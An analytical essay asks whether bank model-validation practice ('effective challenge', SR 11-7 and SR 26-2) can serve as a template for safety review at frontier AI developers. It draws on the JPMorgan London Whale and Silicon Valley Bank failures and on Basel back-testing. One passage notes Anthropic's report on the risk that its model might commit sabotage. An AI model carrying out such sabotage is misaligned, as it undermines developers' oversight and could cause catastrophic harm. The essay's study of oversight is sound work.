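# Where the bank template for effective challenge breaks down at frontier AI developers

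## What effective challenge means in a bank and what it would apply to at an AI developer

Effective challenge is the critical review of a model by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. US bank supervisors made it a guiding principle in 2011. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data and assumptions into an estimate. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value securities, measure risk and work out how much capital to hold. A bank can lose money because a model contains an error or because someone applies a sound model to a market it does not fit. Supervisors call both dangers model risk. Validators do much of the work of containing it. They are bank employees or contractors who review models they did not build.

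Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a comparable decision. Before a developer puts a new model to use, someone in the company has to judge whether it is safe enough, and the company gains if the answer is yes. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask some of their own people to criticise the case for going ahead. These safety reviewers have roughly the same role as validators in a bank. The bank template is attractive because bank supervisors have spent fifteen years writing down and revising what good model review looks like. Whether it fits depends on what makes it work in banks and whether AI developers have the same things.

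### Incentives, competence and influence

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines effective challenge as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify model limitations and assumptions" and bring about appropriate changes. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance as SR 11-7, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text as OCC 2011-12.

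Incentives depend on whether the reviewer has a reason to want the model to pass. Validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model, and no "stake in whether a model is determined to be valid". Separate reporting lines can support independence, but the agencies would judge it by validators' actions and the outcomes. They accept that developers and users may be the best people to do some of the validation work, provided an independent party reviews that work critically and adds its own checks. A bank can also strengthen incentives by tying validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of the validation and to how critical and unbiased the review was, and by building a culture in which people expect others to question their decisions.

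The Federal Reserve and OCC found that criticism from the business staff who use a model every day is lopsided, even though these staff know the model well and have a strong interest in one that works. Users look hardest at the features that affect their own measured performance or pay, and they seldom dispute a result that favours them. A trader, for example, has little reason to complain about a pricing model that makes the trading book look better than it is. Users may also conclude that model risk is low simply because decisions based on the model have turned out well so far.

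Competence means technical knowledge and modelling skill, because validators cannot find flaws in mathematics they cannot follow. It also means familiarity with the line of business and the model's intended use. Developers are an important source of information, but validators should not treat them as objective or as their only source. The agencies ask for the "requisite" expertise, and say that a high level may be needed for complex models. They do not ask that validators match developers in skill.

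Validators need influence for their criticism to lead to changes. This requires explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to take findings up the hierarchy, support from senior management, and a superior with enough standing to see that the bank fixes problems in good time. The agencies say a practical sign of influence is a pattern of actual cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or the way it used one. Such a record is harder to produce without real influence than a reporting line on a chart.

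The definition affects whether a bank may use a model at all. If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until someone resolves them. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model.

### The three parts of validation

Validators start by assessing a model's conceptual soundness, which is whether its design, assumptions and evidence hold up. They do this without waiting for results. They read the documentation and the evidence behind each choice of method and variable, and compare the approach with alternative theories. They also check whether the data resemble the bank's actual portfolio or market, which is especially important when the data come from outside the bank or the product is new. In sensitivity analysis, they change an input slightly,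 and a large change in the output suggests that the model is unstable. Changing several inputs together can reveal unexpected interactions. In stress tests, they set inputs to extreme values to find where the model stops being reliable. Where developers relied on expert opinion, validators check that they did so systematically and recorded their reasons.

Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. Products, clients and markets change, and the model may no longer fit them. Staff verify that the data feeds remain accurate, that the code is correct, and that only approved people can alter it. They also benchmark the model, which means comparing its inputs and outputs with those of another model or data source. Staff should investigate a mismatch, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because the benchmark is itself only another prediction. The Federal Reserve and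 OCC also warn that a close match can give a bank false comfort. If staff repeatedly override the model's output and do better by their own judgement, the model probably needs revision.

Outcomes analysis compares what a model predicted with what happened. Back-testing is a strict form of it. The validator uses a period that was not used to build the model and measures results at the interval the model forecasts, so a daily forecast is compared with a daily result.

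The agencies' example is value-at-risk, a measure of how much a trading operation might lose. If a model puts a desk's one-day value-at-risk at $10 million with 99% confidence, losses should exceed $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or an expected 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days. Two or four such days would not be a concern, but fifteen would be very hard to attribute to chance. The agencies also want validators to check whether these days cluster together and whether losses match the forecast at other points of the distribution. They call for statistical tests and a written explanation of why those tests were chosen, because back-testing does not always give a clear answer even when validators do it well.

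A model with a long forecast horizon is harder to back-test, since years may pass before enough results accumulate. The agencies write that banks should back-test such models anyway and meanwhile track early-warning measures over shorter periods, which supplement back-testing without replacing it. They also write that neither a good fit to the data used in development nor good performance on data that developers held back while building the model counts as a back-test.

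The Federal Reserve and OCC anticipated that a bank sometimes cannot carry out part of this work before it needs the model, especially when the model is new or an existing model has a new application. The bank should document the gap, tell users and senior management about it, and compensate with limits on use, safety margins or extra checks. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a covering letter to banks in the western states, mentions a lack of data and a lack of observable prices as typical reasons for such a gap. The template was therefore written for institutions that might lack a track record for some models, and could manage each gap as a limitation of that model, but had such records for much of their other work.

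### What the 2026 revision kept and what it left out

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. SR 26-2 supersedes SR 11-7, and the consultancy Protiviti (2026) lists OCC 2011-12 among the documents the agencies rescinded.

The rewritten guidance keeps effective challenge, which the agencies now describe as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate model risk and "effect appropriate changes" throughout a model's life. These experts need enough knowledge to challenge critically and objectively, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence in the organisation to bring about change. These requirements correspond to competence, incentives and influence in the older text, although the passage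 on effective challenge no longer mentions pay or corporate culture.

The larger change is in how much freedom a bank has. The agencies write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is a shift of emphasis more than a reversal, since the 2011 text already told banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes. Still, it removes an easy objection to the comparison with AI developers, because a developer does not fall short of the bank standard merely by having no separate validation department. The test is whether anybody there reviews the case for a model rigorously and gets results.

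The older guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, but the agencies now let timing and frequency vary with the model and with practical constraints. They accept that a bank may have an urgent business need to use a model before validators have finished, in which case it should tell those affected about the limitations and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. For some models, they consider it less practical to assess the underlying theory than to use benchmarking or measures of interpretability (what drives a model's output). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies say a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for not following it.

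The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies also left the technology that frontier developers make out of the guidance. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI model. For the excluded kinds, a bank's general risk management practices should guide its choice of controls.

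That footnote concerns AI as a tool that banks use, and the guidance never applied to AI developers. The agencies gave novelty as their reason for excluding such systems, and did not say that effective challenge cannot work for them. But the exclusion means that SR 26-2 offers no official account of how to validate a large language model, the kind of AI model that produces text. Anyone who wants to use the bank template at an AI developer has to work out independently how it fits, and the older text is the better place to start because it is more detailed.

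### What a safety reviewer reviews

A bank model exists to produce an estimate, and a validator tests that estimate. A large language model produces prose, code and actions, most of which are not estimates. The developer has to be right that the risk of using the AI model is acceptable. That claim, together with the evidence and reasoning that support it, is the counterpart of the bank's estimate. Because banks and AI developers both use the word "model", a reader could mistake the AI model itself for the counterpart of the bank's model and conclude that a safety reviewer should test it as a validator tests a credit model.

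The documented claims and evidence make up a safety argument. Developers publish safety arguments as safety cases, as risk reports, or as part of the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. The safety case is the oldest of the three, and engineers in safety-critical industries used it long before AI developers did. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

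A bank's validator checks whether losses behave as the value-at-risk model's $10 million figure implies. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that, in its judgement, its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, roughly the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, even though its rules did not yet require a full case on that subject. A reviewer of that report, by contrast with the bank's validator, checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion about Claude, which can't be settled by running Claude and finding that it works well.

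Anthropic has since moved its whole policy in this direction. Earlier versions set out safety levels, each with a list of required controls. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the levels only to describe present safeguards. For future capabilities, the company found such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. For AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets, for example, a developer should make "a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage" that would substantially and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The quality of the reviewer also matters more, because judging the strength of an argument takes more judgement than checking whether listed controls are present.

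Read literally, the 2011 guidance does not count a safety argument as a model. The Federal Reserve and OCC allowed a model's inputs to rest wholly on expert judgement but required its output to be a quantity, and a safety argument's output is a verdict. In a footnote, the agencies added that banks should also put their more qualitative methods through a rigorous control process. Parts of a safety argument come closer to the bank definition. For example, a test of how much an AI model helps a novice with a dangerous task turns observations into a number, and a bank validator would know to ask whether the sample was representative and whether the result holds when the conditions change. But the decision to go ahead rests on more than such numbers, and the bank template applies to the argument as a whole only by analogy.

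### Who reviews safety arguments now

Developers describe their review procedures in frontier safety policies, which are company protocols for keeping the risks of advanced AI models at an acceptable level. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. They record what a developer has committed to do, which may differ from what it does before a release.

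Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its review centres on the Risk Report, which the company commits to publishing every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. It must describe the threats, the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

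Anthropic's own subject matter experts carry out the risk assessments and draft the report. The company then solicits internal feedback to find weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places where the report needs more evidence. It will usually consult trusted outside experts as well. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how it affects the company's plans to deploy or develop models. After approving the report, they promptly send it, with their decision and the internal feedback, to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the management that can elect some of the directors.

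The board and the trust ordinarily learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. But both must explicitly approve the report if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that its own systems add relatively little to the danger that other developers' systems already create.

The step that most resembles effective challenge is the internal feedback, which Anthropic describes in two or three sentences. The company does not specify who gives the feedback or whether those people may have worked on the model. It may use the feedback to improve the report, but it does not promise that the drafters will answer each objection. The feedback does go with the report to the two decision-makers and then to the board and the trust, so a criticism that the executives do not find persuasive should still reach the people above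 them. Anthropic requires review by outside organisations only in certain cases, such as a heavily redacted report on a model that can automate AI research.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model, but it has committed to publishing a separate analysis of any model it publicly deploys that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The Responsible Scaling Officer's listed duties include approving deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments, overseeing resources for the policy and making judgement calls about what the policy means. For internal models put into use between two Risk Reports, Anthropic has to explain in the later report how it made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable given new information.

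OpenAI's standing review body is the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes it as an internal, cross-functional group of leaders that oversees the framework and recommends the level and type of safeguards. According to the news site AiNews, the group can recommend deployment, ask for stronger protections or delay a release, while the company's leadership makes the final decision. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities by severity. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged for the first time that a model had reached Critical, in this case for cybersecurity.

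OpenAI was changing its safety arrangements when it made that judgement. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported, the company was writing another version and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputes this.

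Then, on 28 September, the company published guidelines for an earlier stage, model training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases for AI models as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

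These guidelines contain a step that a bank validator would find familiar. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, once the safety documentation is complete, another member of staff writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently assessing the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including research heads or vice-presidents, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Writing the dissent report does not in itself give the staff member a veto. OpenAI also wants the leaders in charge of a run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and wants internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee to have access to the document. The company was still putting all this into practice when it published the guidelines, and expected to revise them within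 weeks. Three dismissed safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the bodies they regarded as responsible for overseeing safety at the company, including the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties review to a list of critical capability levels. Once a model reaches one of them, the company deploys it externally only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. Here, too, people in the company's own hierarchy make the decision.

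### The argument from four conditions

On paper, banks and AI developers look alike in that one person drafts a case, another criticises it, and someone with authority decides. The argument against using the bank template at AI developers is that this likeness hides the conditions that make criticism effective in a bank. This argument has four premises.

1. Banks have recorded outcomes. A bank model's forecasts sooner or later meet results, so a validator can show that a model is wrong. A claim that an AI model will not contribute to a catastrophe meets no comparable record.
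2. Bank validators match the builders in skill. At a frontier developer, the people who know enough to criticise a safety argument are few, and most of them are busy building the models.
3. Bank validators have no stake in the verdict. Safety reviewers belong to a small company or team whose fortunes, and whose sense of mission, depend on the models they review.
4. Banks face outside examination. An examiner, a government official who inspects the bank, can look at the validators' work as well. No official routinely does the same for safety reviewers.

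If bank challenge works because of these conditions, and AI developers lack them, then the template fails at AI developers.

Some of the premises follow the supervisors' wording more closely than others. The third repeats the 2011 text almost exactly, and the first draws on outcomes analysis. The second goes further than the agencies, which asked for sufficient skill, not equal skill. The fourth comes from the setting in which the guidance is used, not from the definition of effective challenge. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco described the guidance as being for use by both banks and the supervisors who assess them. The fourth premise also affects influence, because a bank's management has more reason to listen to its validators when an outsider may ask what happened to their findings.

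Each premise also joins a claim about banks to a claim about AI developers, and either could be false. For instance, if validators catch bad models without much help from recorded outcomes, the lack of such a record at AI developers matters less than it seems. The final step is also open to question because it assumes that nothing can make up for a missing condition, whereas the 2011 guidance allowed banks to use partly validated models under compensating controls. Each premise therefore needs testing for both banks and AI developers, beginning with whether effective challenge has worked as well in banks as the argument assumes.

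## How effective challenge has performed in banks

In 2012, nine months after the Federal Reserve and OCC issued their guidance, JPMorgan Chase's specialist model review group approved a faulty model that halved the reported risk of an investment unit. One of that unit's portfolios lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank also had daily trading results to compare its models with and federal examiners who watched it continuously. The case counts against an assumption behind the argument from four conditions, that effective challenge works in banks because all four are present there.

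Two long inquiries examined the case. A task force of JPMorgan's own managers reported in January 2013, and a board committee agreed with the substance of its findings, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* that March. The task force attributed most of the modelling failure to poor process, while the subcommittee gave more weight to the unit's wish for a lower number.

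### A model that halved the reported risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its synthetic credit portfolio held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. In the first three months of 2012, Bruno Iksil, the trader whom the press later nicknamed the London Whale, and his colleagues increased the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion in net face value, by the subcommittee's count.

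Value-at-risk rose as the positions grew. In mid-January the investment office exceeded its own limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month instead of making the traders shrink the portfolio. According to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), they did this because they expected a lower value-at-risk figure.

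The lower figure was to come from a new model, which the office had begun developing in 2011, before the breach. The traders believed the old model overstated their risk, and international capital rules were changing, so the office already had legitimate reasons to replace it. The breach made the replacement more urgent. The man who built the new model was an accomplished mathematician, but the task force found he had never developed a value-at-risk model before and had asked for more support than he got.

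When the bank switched models on 30 January, its reported value-at-risk immediately appeared to fall by half (Metrick, 2019, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*). The subcommittee gives the office's figures as $132 million before the change and $66 million after it. The traders had not sold anything to cause the drop.

### What the reviewers found and what they left unfinished

The bank's Model Review Group had examined the model before the switch and found faults. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes the task force's description of a calculation that ran "through a series of Excel spreadsheets", with staff copying and pasting data from one to the next by hand. The reviewers saw that this could lead to mistakes. They also saw that the model gave some rarely traded derivatives the same price from one day to the next, which made them look riskless and lowered the estimate of volatility.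 The group told the investment office to automate the calculation and correct the pricing, and approved the model.

The task force listed many shortcomings in the review. The reviewers relied heavily on test results supplied by the investment office. They accepted a limited back-test because the office lacked the historical position records needed for a fuller one. They also did not compare the new model's results with the old model's, apparently because they thought the new method was plainly better. This omission was serious because comparison with another model is standard benchmarking, and a reviewer who saw that one figure was half the other would have had to ask why.

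The reviewers also lacked good grounds for believing that the investment office could automate the spreadsheets on the promised schedule, and nobody checked afterwards whether it had. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure from the investment office. That haste may have made them more willing to overlook the operational problems.

After the losses, the Model Review Group looked again and found that the office was still copying and pasting, and that the spreadsheets contained further errors. In the worst of them, a formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average, which halved every calculated change. For a rate that rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would have given 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or about 9.5%.

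The task force thought this error had probably halved the volatility estimate and lowered value-at-risk. Part of the drop from $132 million to $66 million probably came from the new method itself rather than the error, because managers had expected a lower figure before the switch. To find the error, someone had to recalculate a few results independently and compare them with the spreadsheet, which did not take unusual mathematical talent.

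Kwak suggests that nobody looked for the mistake because it helped the traders. It halved the risk estimate, which let them place larger bets. Had it doubled the estimate, they would have lost room to trade, and the office's own modellers would have looked for the cause. The Federal Reserve and OCC had described the same tendency in 2011, noting that model users are less likely to question results that favour them.

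The bank kept the model for a little over three months. During that time, Iksil, his colleagues and their managers also disregarded several other risk measures and limits. On 23 March the chief investment officer learned that the traders had breached a limit on how much they could lose if credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, widened by 10%. Metrick writes that she ordered an immediate halt to trading. A cruder measure, separate from the new model, had prompted the halt when value-at-risk had not, but by then the positions were too big to sell without heavy losses. On 10 May JPMorgan disclosed losses of about $2 billion and said it had gone back to the old model. That model put the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter at $129 million, compared with the $67 million the bank had originally reported.

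### Which conditions held at JPMorgan

The bank could claim all four conditions in January 2012. Markets produce prices every day, so its reviewers had outcomes to work with in principle. But they lacked the position records for a proper back-test when they approved the model, and three months of results would have been little evidence for judging it later. Outcomes are also a weak check when the people under review record them. The traders valued their own positions, and the subcommittee found that they had chosen values that hid part of the losses. In July the bank cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million because it no longer trusted those valuations.

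The reviewers missed the formula error because they did not check the implementation closely. Lack of skill had little to do with it, since they understood the model well enough to find two of its main weaknesses before approval. Better mathematicians with the same deadline might well have missed the error too.

The reviewers also formally met the third condition, since they did not trade the portfolio and JPMorgan described the group as independent. But the investment office had a lot at stake in the approval, and the task force's evidence of pressure suggests that the reviewers felt some of the office's urgency. Reviewers who gain nothing by approving a model may still be worse off for rejecting it.

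The outside examiner was the OCC. According to the subcommittee, the bank told the OCC about the January limit breach and said that a new model would cut the figure, and the examiners did not press the matter. The bank also omitted information about the investment office's results from its routine reports to them. The Federal Reserve and the OCC did issue consent orders requiring the bank to make changes, but JPMorgan Chase dates those orders to 14 January 2013, eight months after it disclosed the losses.

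The reviewers mainly lacked influence, which the 2011 guidance requires but which is not one of the four conditions. They could record that the spreadsheets needed automating, but they did not make approval depend on it, and neither did anyone with authority over the investment office. The guidance advised holding back or restricting such a model, but JPMorgan began using it immediately, which gave the traders more room under their limits.

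Most of the remedies the board committee recommended also concern who hears a reviewer's criticism and who makes sure someone acts on it. The committee recommended more systematic reports to directors on model approval and significant model risk. It wanted management to know what the board expected of the capabilities, stature and independence of risk staff, and it wanted people with risk expertise in internal audit, the unit that checks whether a bank carries out its own controls. The directors' risk committee would also have to agree before management hired or fired the chief risk officer.

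A defender of the four conditions could argue, with some justification, that JPMorgan met them only in name, because the back-test was thin, the reviewers were under pressure and the examiners were inattentive. But if a condition counts as met only when the review succeeds, the claim that the conditions make review succeed is true by definition and gives no guidance. Saying that the conditions were met only in name is also little help to anyone judging a review from outside. An observer at JPMorgan in January 2012 would have found a separate review group, a written list of faults and a formal approval. An observer at an AI developer might find internal comments on a risk report and the chief executive's signature. Both would still need to know which criticisms someone had acted on before the decision took effect.

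### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review notes that the bank was subject to heightened standards because of its size and "failed nonetheless". The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, attributes the failure to customers who were too alike, too many deposits above the insured limit, and management's pursuit of growth without adequate controls. The bank had also put much of its new money into long-term securities when interest rates were low.

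Bonds of that kind lose value when rates rise. Deposits can offset some of the loss, because a bank that keeps cheap deposits for years benefits as rates go up. How much they offset depends on how long customers leave their money, which the bank has to assume. Suppose a bank holds $100 of bonds that lose 6% of their value when rates rise by one percentage point, against $90 of deposits. If the bank assumes the deposits will stay about two years, they offset roughly 2% of $90, or $1.80, and the bank is $4.20 worse off. If it assumes five years, they offset $4.50 and the loss shrinks to $1.50, even though the bonds are the same.

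Silicon Valley Bank's model had repeatedly shown interest-rate risk above the bank's own limits. In April 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's review, management responded by assuming that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the modelled risk but not the actual risk. The bank had commissioned a study of its deposits, but the Federal Reserve judged the new assumption poorly supported because deposits had grown very fast, the relevant history was short and rising rates tend to draw deposits away. Over the same period, the bank removed hedges that would have protected it against higher rates. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023.

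CCUL, a trade body for credit unions, reports from the review that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for its peers. Yet the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the same review record that it rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, despite repeatedly observing weak risk management. It rated the bank's liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, as strong. Supervisors issued a formal finding on the bank's interest-rate modelling in November 2022 and planned to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank collapsed before they did.

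The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own supervision, so the case is better evidence about examiners than about validators. The deposit assumption also did not cause the failure by itself, because the bonds and the uninsured deposits would have been dangerous under any model. The case still closely resembles JPMorgan's. Each bank breached a limit and then changed its model, which made the breach disappear, and officials who knew of problems did not act in time. Recorded outcomes were even less useful here than at JPMorgan, because the clearest evidence about how long depositors would stay was the run that destroyed the bank.

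### Evidence from larger samples

Two failures cannot show how often validation succeeds. A direct test would compare later errors or losses across similar models or similar banks with and without independent validation. No published study appears to have done this. Such a study would be difficult because large US banks all have to validate their models, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Banks also rarely publish their validators' findings, and the law keeps examiners' reports confidential.

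The closest evidence concerns risk management as a whole. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) measured how strong and independent the risk function was at large US bank holding companies, using an index that included whether the bank had a chief risk officer and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Companies that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during it. This fits the view that a reviewer's standing matters, because relative pay is a fair sign of standing. But the index does not measure validation, and a cautious board might both pay its risk officer well and avoid reckless loans.

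Other researchers have measured how accurate banks' models are, with mixed results. Kwak reasoned that if only flattering errors survive, banks should systematically underestimate value-at-risk. *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found that the six largest Canadian banks overestimated it. Losses should have exceeded the 99% estimate on about 74 of 7,354 trading days, but did so on only two. Although these banks rarely lost more than they estimated, their models were badly calibrated, and review had not corrected them.

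Incentives seem to matter more when a bank is short of capital. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that in the quarter after a bank's equity fell, its trading losses exceeded its own risk estimates more often. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared different banks' estimates of the same borrower's risk, using large loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, and differences in the estimated probability of default reached one percentage point across a portfolio. Banks are supposed to validate models of this kind, so validation evidently leaves room for bias when a bank has a strong incentive to report lower risk. Neither study can show how much larger the bias would be without validators.

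Bankers can fairly reply that prevented losses, unlike failures, go unseen. When a validator gets a formula corrected before anyone trades on it, no public inquiry follows. Cases such as JPMorgan's come to light because review failed, and for each of them there may be hundreds of models that validators repaired. Two disasters are therefore not enough to conclude that validation is useless.

It does not show that validation works, however. A bank could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing how many models its validators changed or rejected, and how the corrections affected the estimates. If banks below the size threshold in the 2026 revision cut back on validation, researchers could also compare those banks' later errors with the errors of banks just above it. Until someone does such work, the claim that effective challenge reduces losses in banks rests on professional judgement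 and plausible reasoning.

The JPMorgan case shows that the four conditions do not guarantee effective challenge, even if many successes went unseen. An AI developer that met all four could still approve a bad safety argument if it treated its reviewers' objections as a list of things to fix later. It is harder to tell whether the conditions are necessary, because neither bank lacked any of them entirely. But each condition helped least where it was weakest, so review would plausibly be worse without them.

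The size of the loss a company can survive also matters. JPMorgan Chase reported record net earnings of $21.3 billion for 2012, the year of the failed trades, and could afford to replace the managers responsible, claw back pay and rebuild its controls. Bank validation developed at institutions that can usually survive a reviewer's mistake and learn from it. If a safety reviewer wrongly accepts that an AI model will not contribute to a catastrophe, the company and everyone else may not have that chance.

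## Why safety claims about AI models cannot be back-tested

JPMorgan's reviewers approved a faulty model in 2012, and trading losses led the bank to re-examine it. No comparable results can test a claim that an AI model will not contribute to a catastrophe unless a catastrophe happens, and by then it would be too late to correct the mistake. The first premise of the argument from four conditions relies on this contrast. The premise is largely right about AI developers, but it overstates how well banks can test their models, because they cannot properly back-test several important kinds of model either.

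### What back-testing does for a validator

A back-test can show a validator faults that the documentation does not reveal. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and supervisors, made back-testing part of its rules on trading risk in 1996. Under its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), banks should record and explain each day when losses exceed the model's estimate. An overseas office may have reported its positions wrongly, or a computer may have divided by 250 instead of 225. Other possible causes are a model that is too coarse for some instruments, a market that moved more than anyone expected, and bad luck. A bank should fix calculation errors promptly but has nothing to repair if the cause was bad luck. If it runs the test separately for each trading unit, it can often trace a problem to the desk where it began.

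Banks can also use results, rather than seniority or persistence, to settle disagreements between a model's builder and its validator. Suppose the builder wants to estimate volatility from ten years of prices, and the validator thinks the latest year is a better guide. Both positions are reasonable before the results are in. For changes to an existing model, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommend running the original and adjusted versions side by side and comparing both with actual outcomes. If the adjusted version does no better, everyone involved should expect to change it further, or even redesign it, before it replaces the original.

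Over several years, back-testing results can also show which validators are good. A validator who warns that a model understates risk is making a forecast, as is one who approves it. A head of risk who kept track could see whose forecasts were right. The 2011 guidance does not describe this use of back-testing, and a single validator may review too few models to be judged with confidence. But without outcomes, a manager can judge reviewers only by their reputation and how convincing they sound.

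### The Basel traffic-light test

The committee's test uses a bank's 99% one-day value-at-risk. Every quarter, the bank looks back over about 250 trading days and counts the exceedances, the days on which it lost more than the estimate. A correct model should have 2.5 on average. If the days are independent of one another, the chance of no exceedances is 0.99 to the power of 250, or 8.1%. The binomial distribution also gives the chance of every other count.

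The current version of the test, in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, includes these probabilities. A correct model has five or more exceedances in 10.8% of such periods, just by chance. A model that covers only 97% of days should have 7.5 exceedances on average, yet it has four or fewer 12.8% of the time. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other:

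| Supervisor rejects the model at | Chance of rejecting a correct model | Chance of accepting a model with 97% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more exceedances | 45.7% | 1.9% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | under 0.1% | 77.9% |

Because no cut-off keeps both errors low, the committee uses three zones. A model with up to four exceedances is in the green zone, where supervisors generally do nothing. A model with five to nine is in the amber zone, where the bank has to show that the model is sound or accept a higher capital requirement. A model with ten or more is in the red zone, where supervisors presume that something is wrong with it. The multiplier on the capital requirement rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 1.7 at five exceedances and 2 in the red zone.

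A model with 97% coverage instead of 99% significantly understates a bank's value-at-risk. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the 97% level is 1.88 standard deviations from the average and the 99% level is 2.33, so a bank that should report a value-at-risk of $10 million would report about $8.1 million.

A year of data is therefore a fairly weak test. The Basel Committee acknowledged this in 1996, but preferred an imperfect test to "a purely judgmental standard". The test becomes stronger as data accumulate. Over 1,000 trading days, or about four years, a correct model should have 10 exceedances and a model with 97% coverage should have 30. A supervisor who rejected models with 18 or more exceedances would misjudge either model less than 2% of the time.

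The committee asked banks to test one-day risk estimates rather than ten-day ones, because a large bank's positions change too much in ten days for a comparison with trading results to mean anything. Banks also work out what they would have gained or lost if the previous day's closing positions had stayed the same, so that new trades and fee income do not obscure the result.

### What years without a catastrophe can show

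A safety argument rarely contains a forecast that anyone could back-test. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed the published frameworks of five AI developers, in versions from 2023 to early 2025. None provided for putting probabilities on risk. The essay argues that developers should state their estimates even if these are guesses, as NASA often does for catastrophic failures. Critics could then dispute them.

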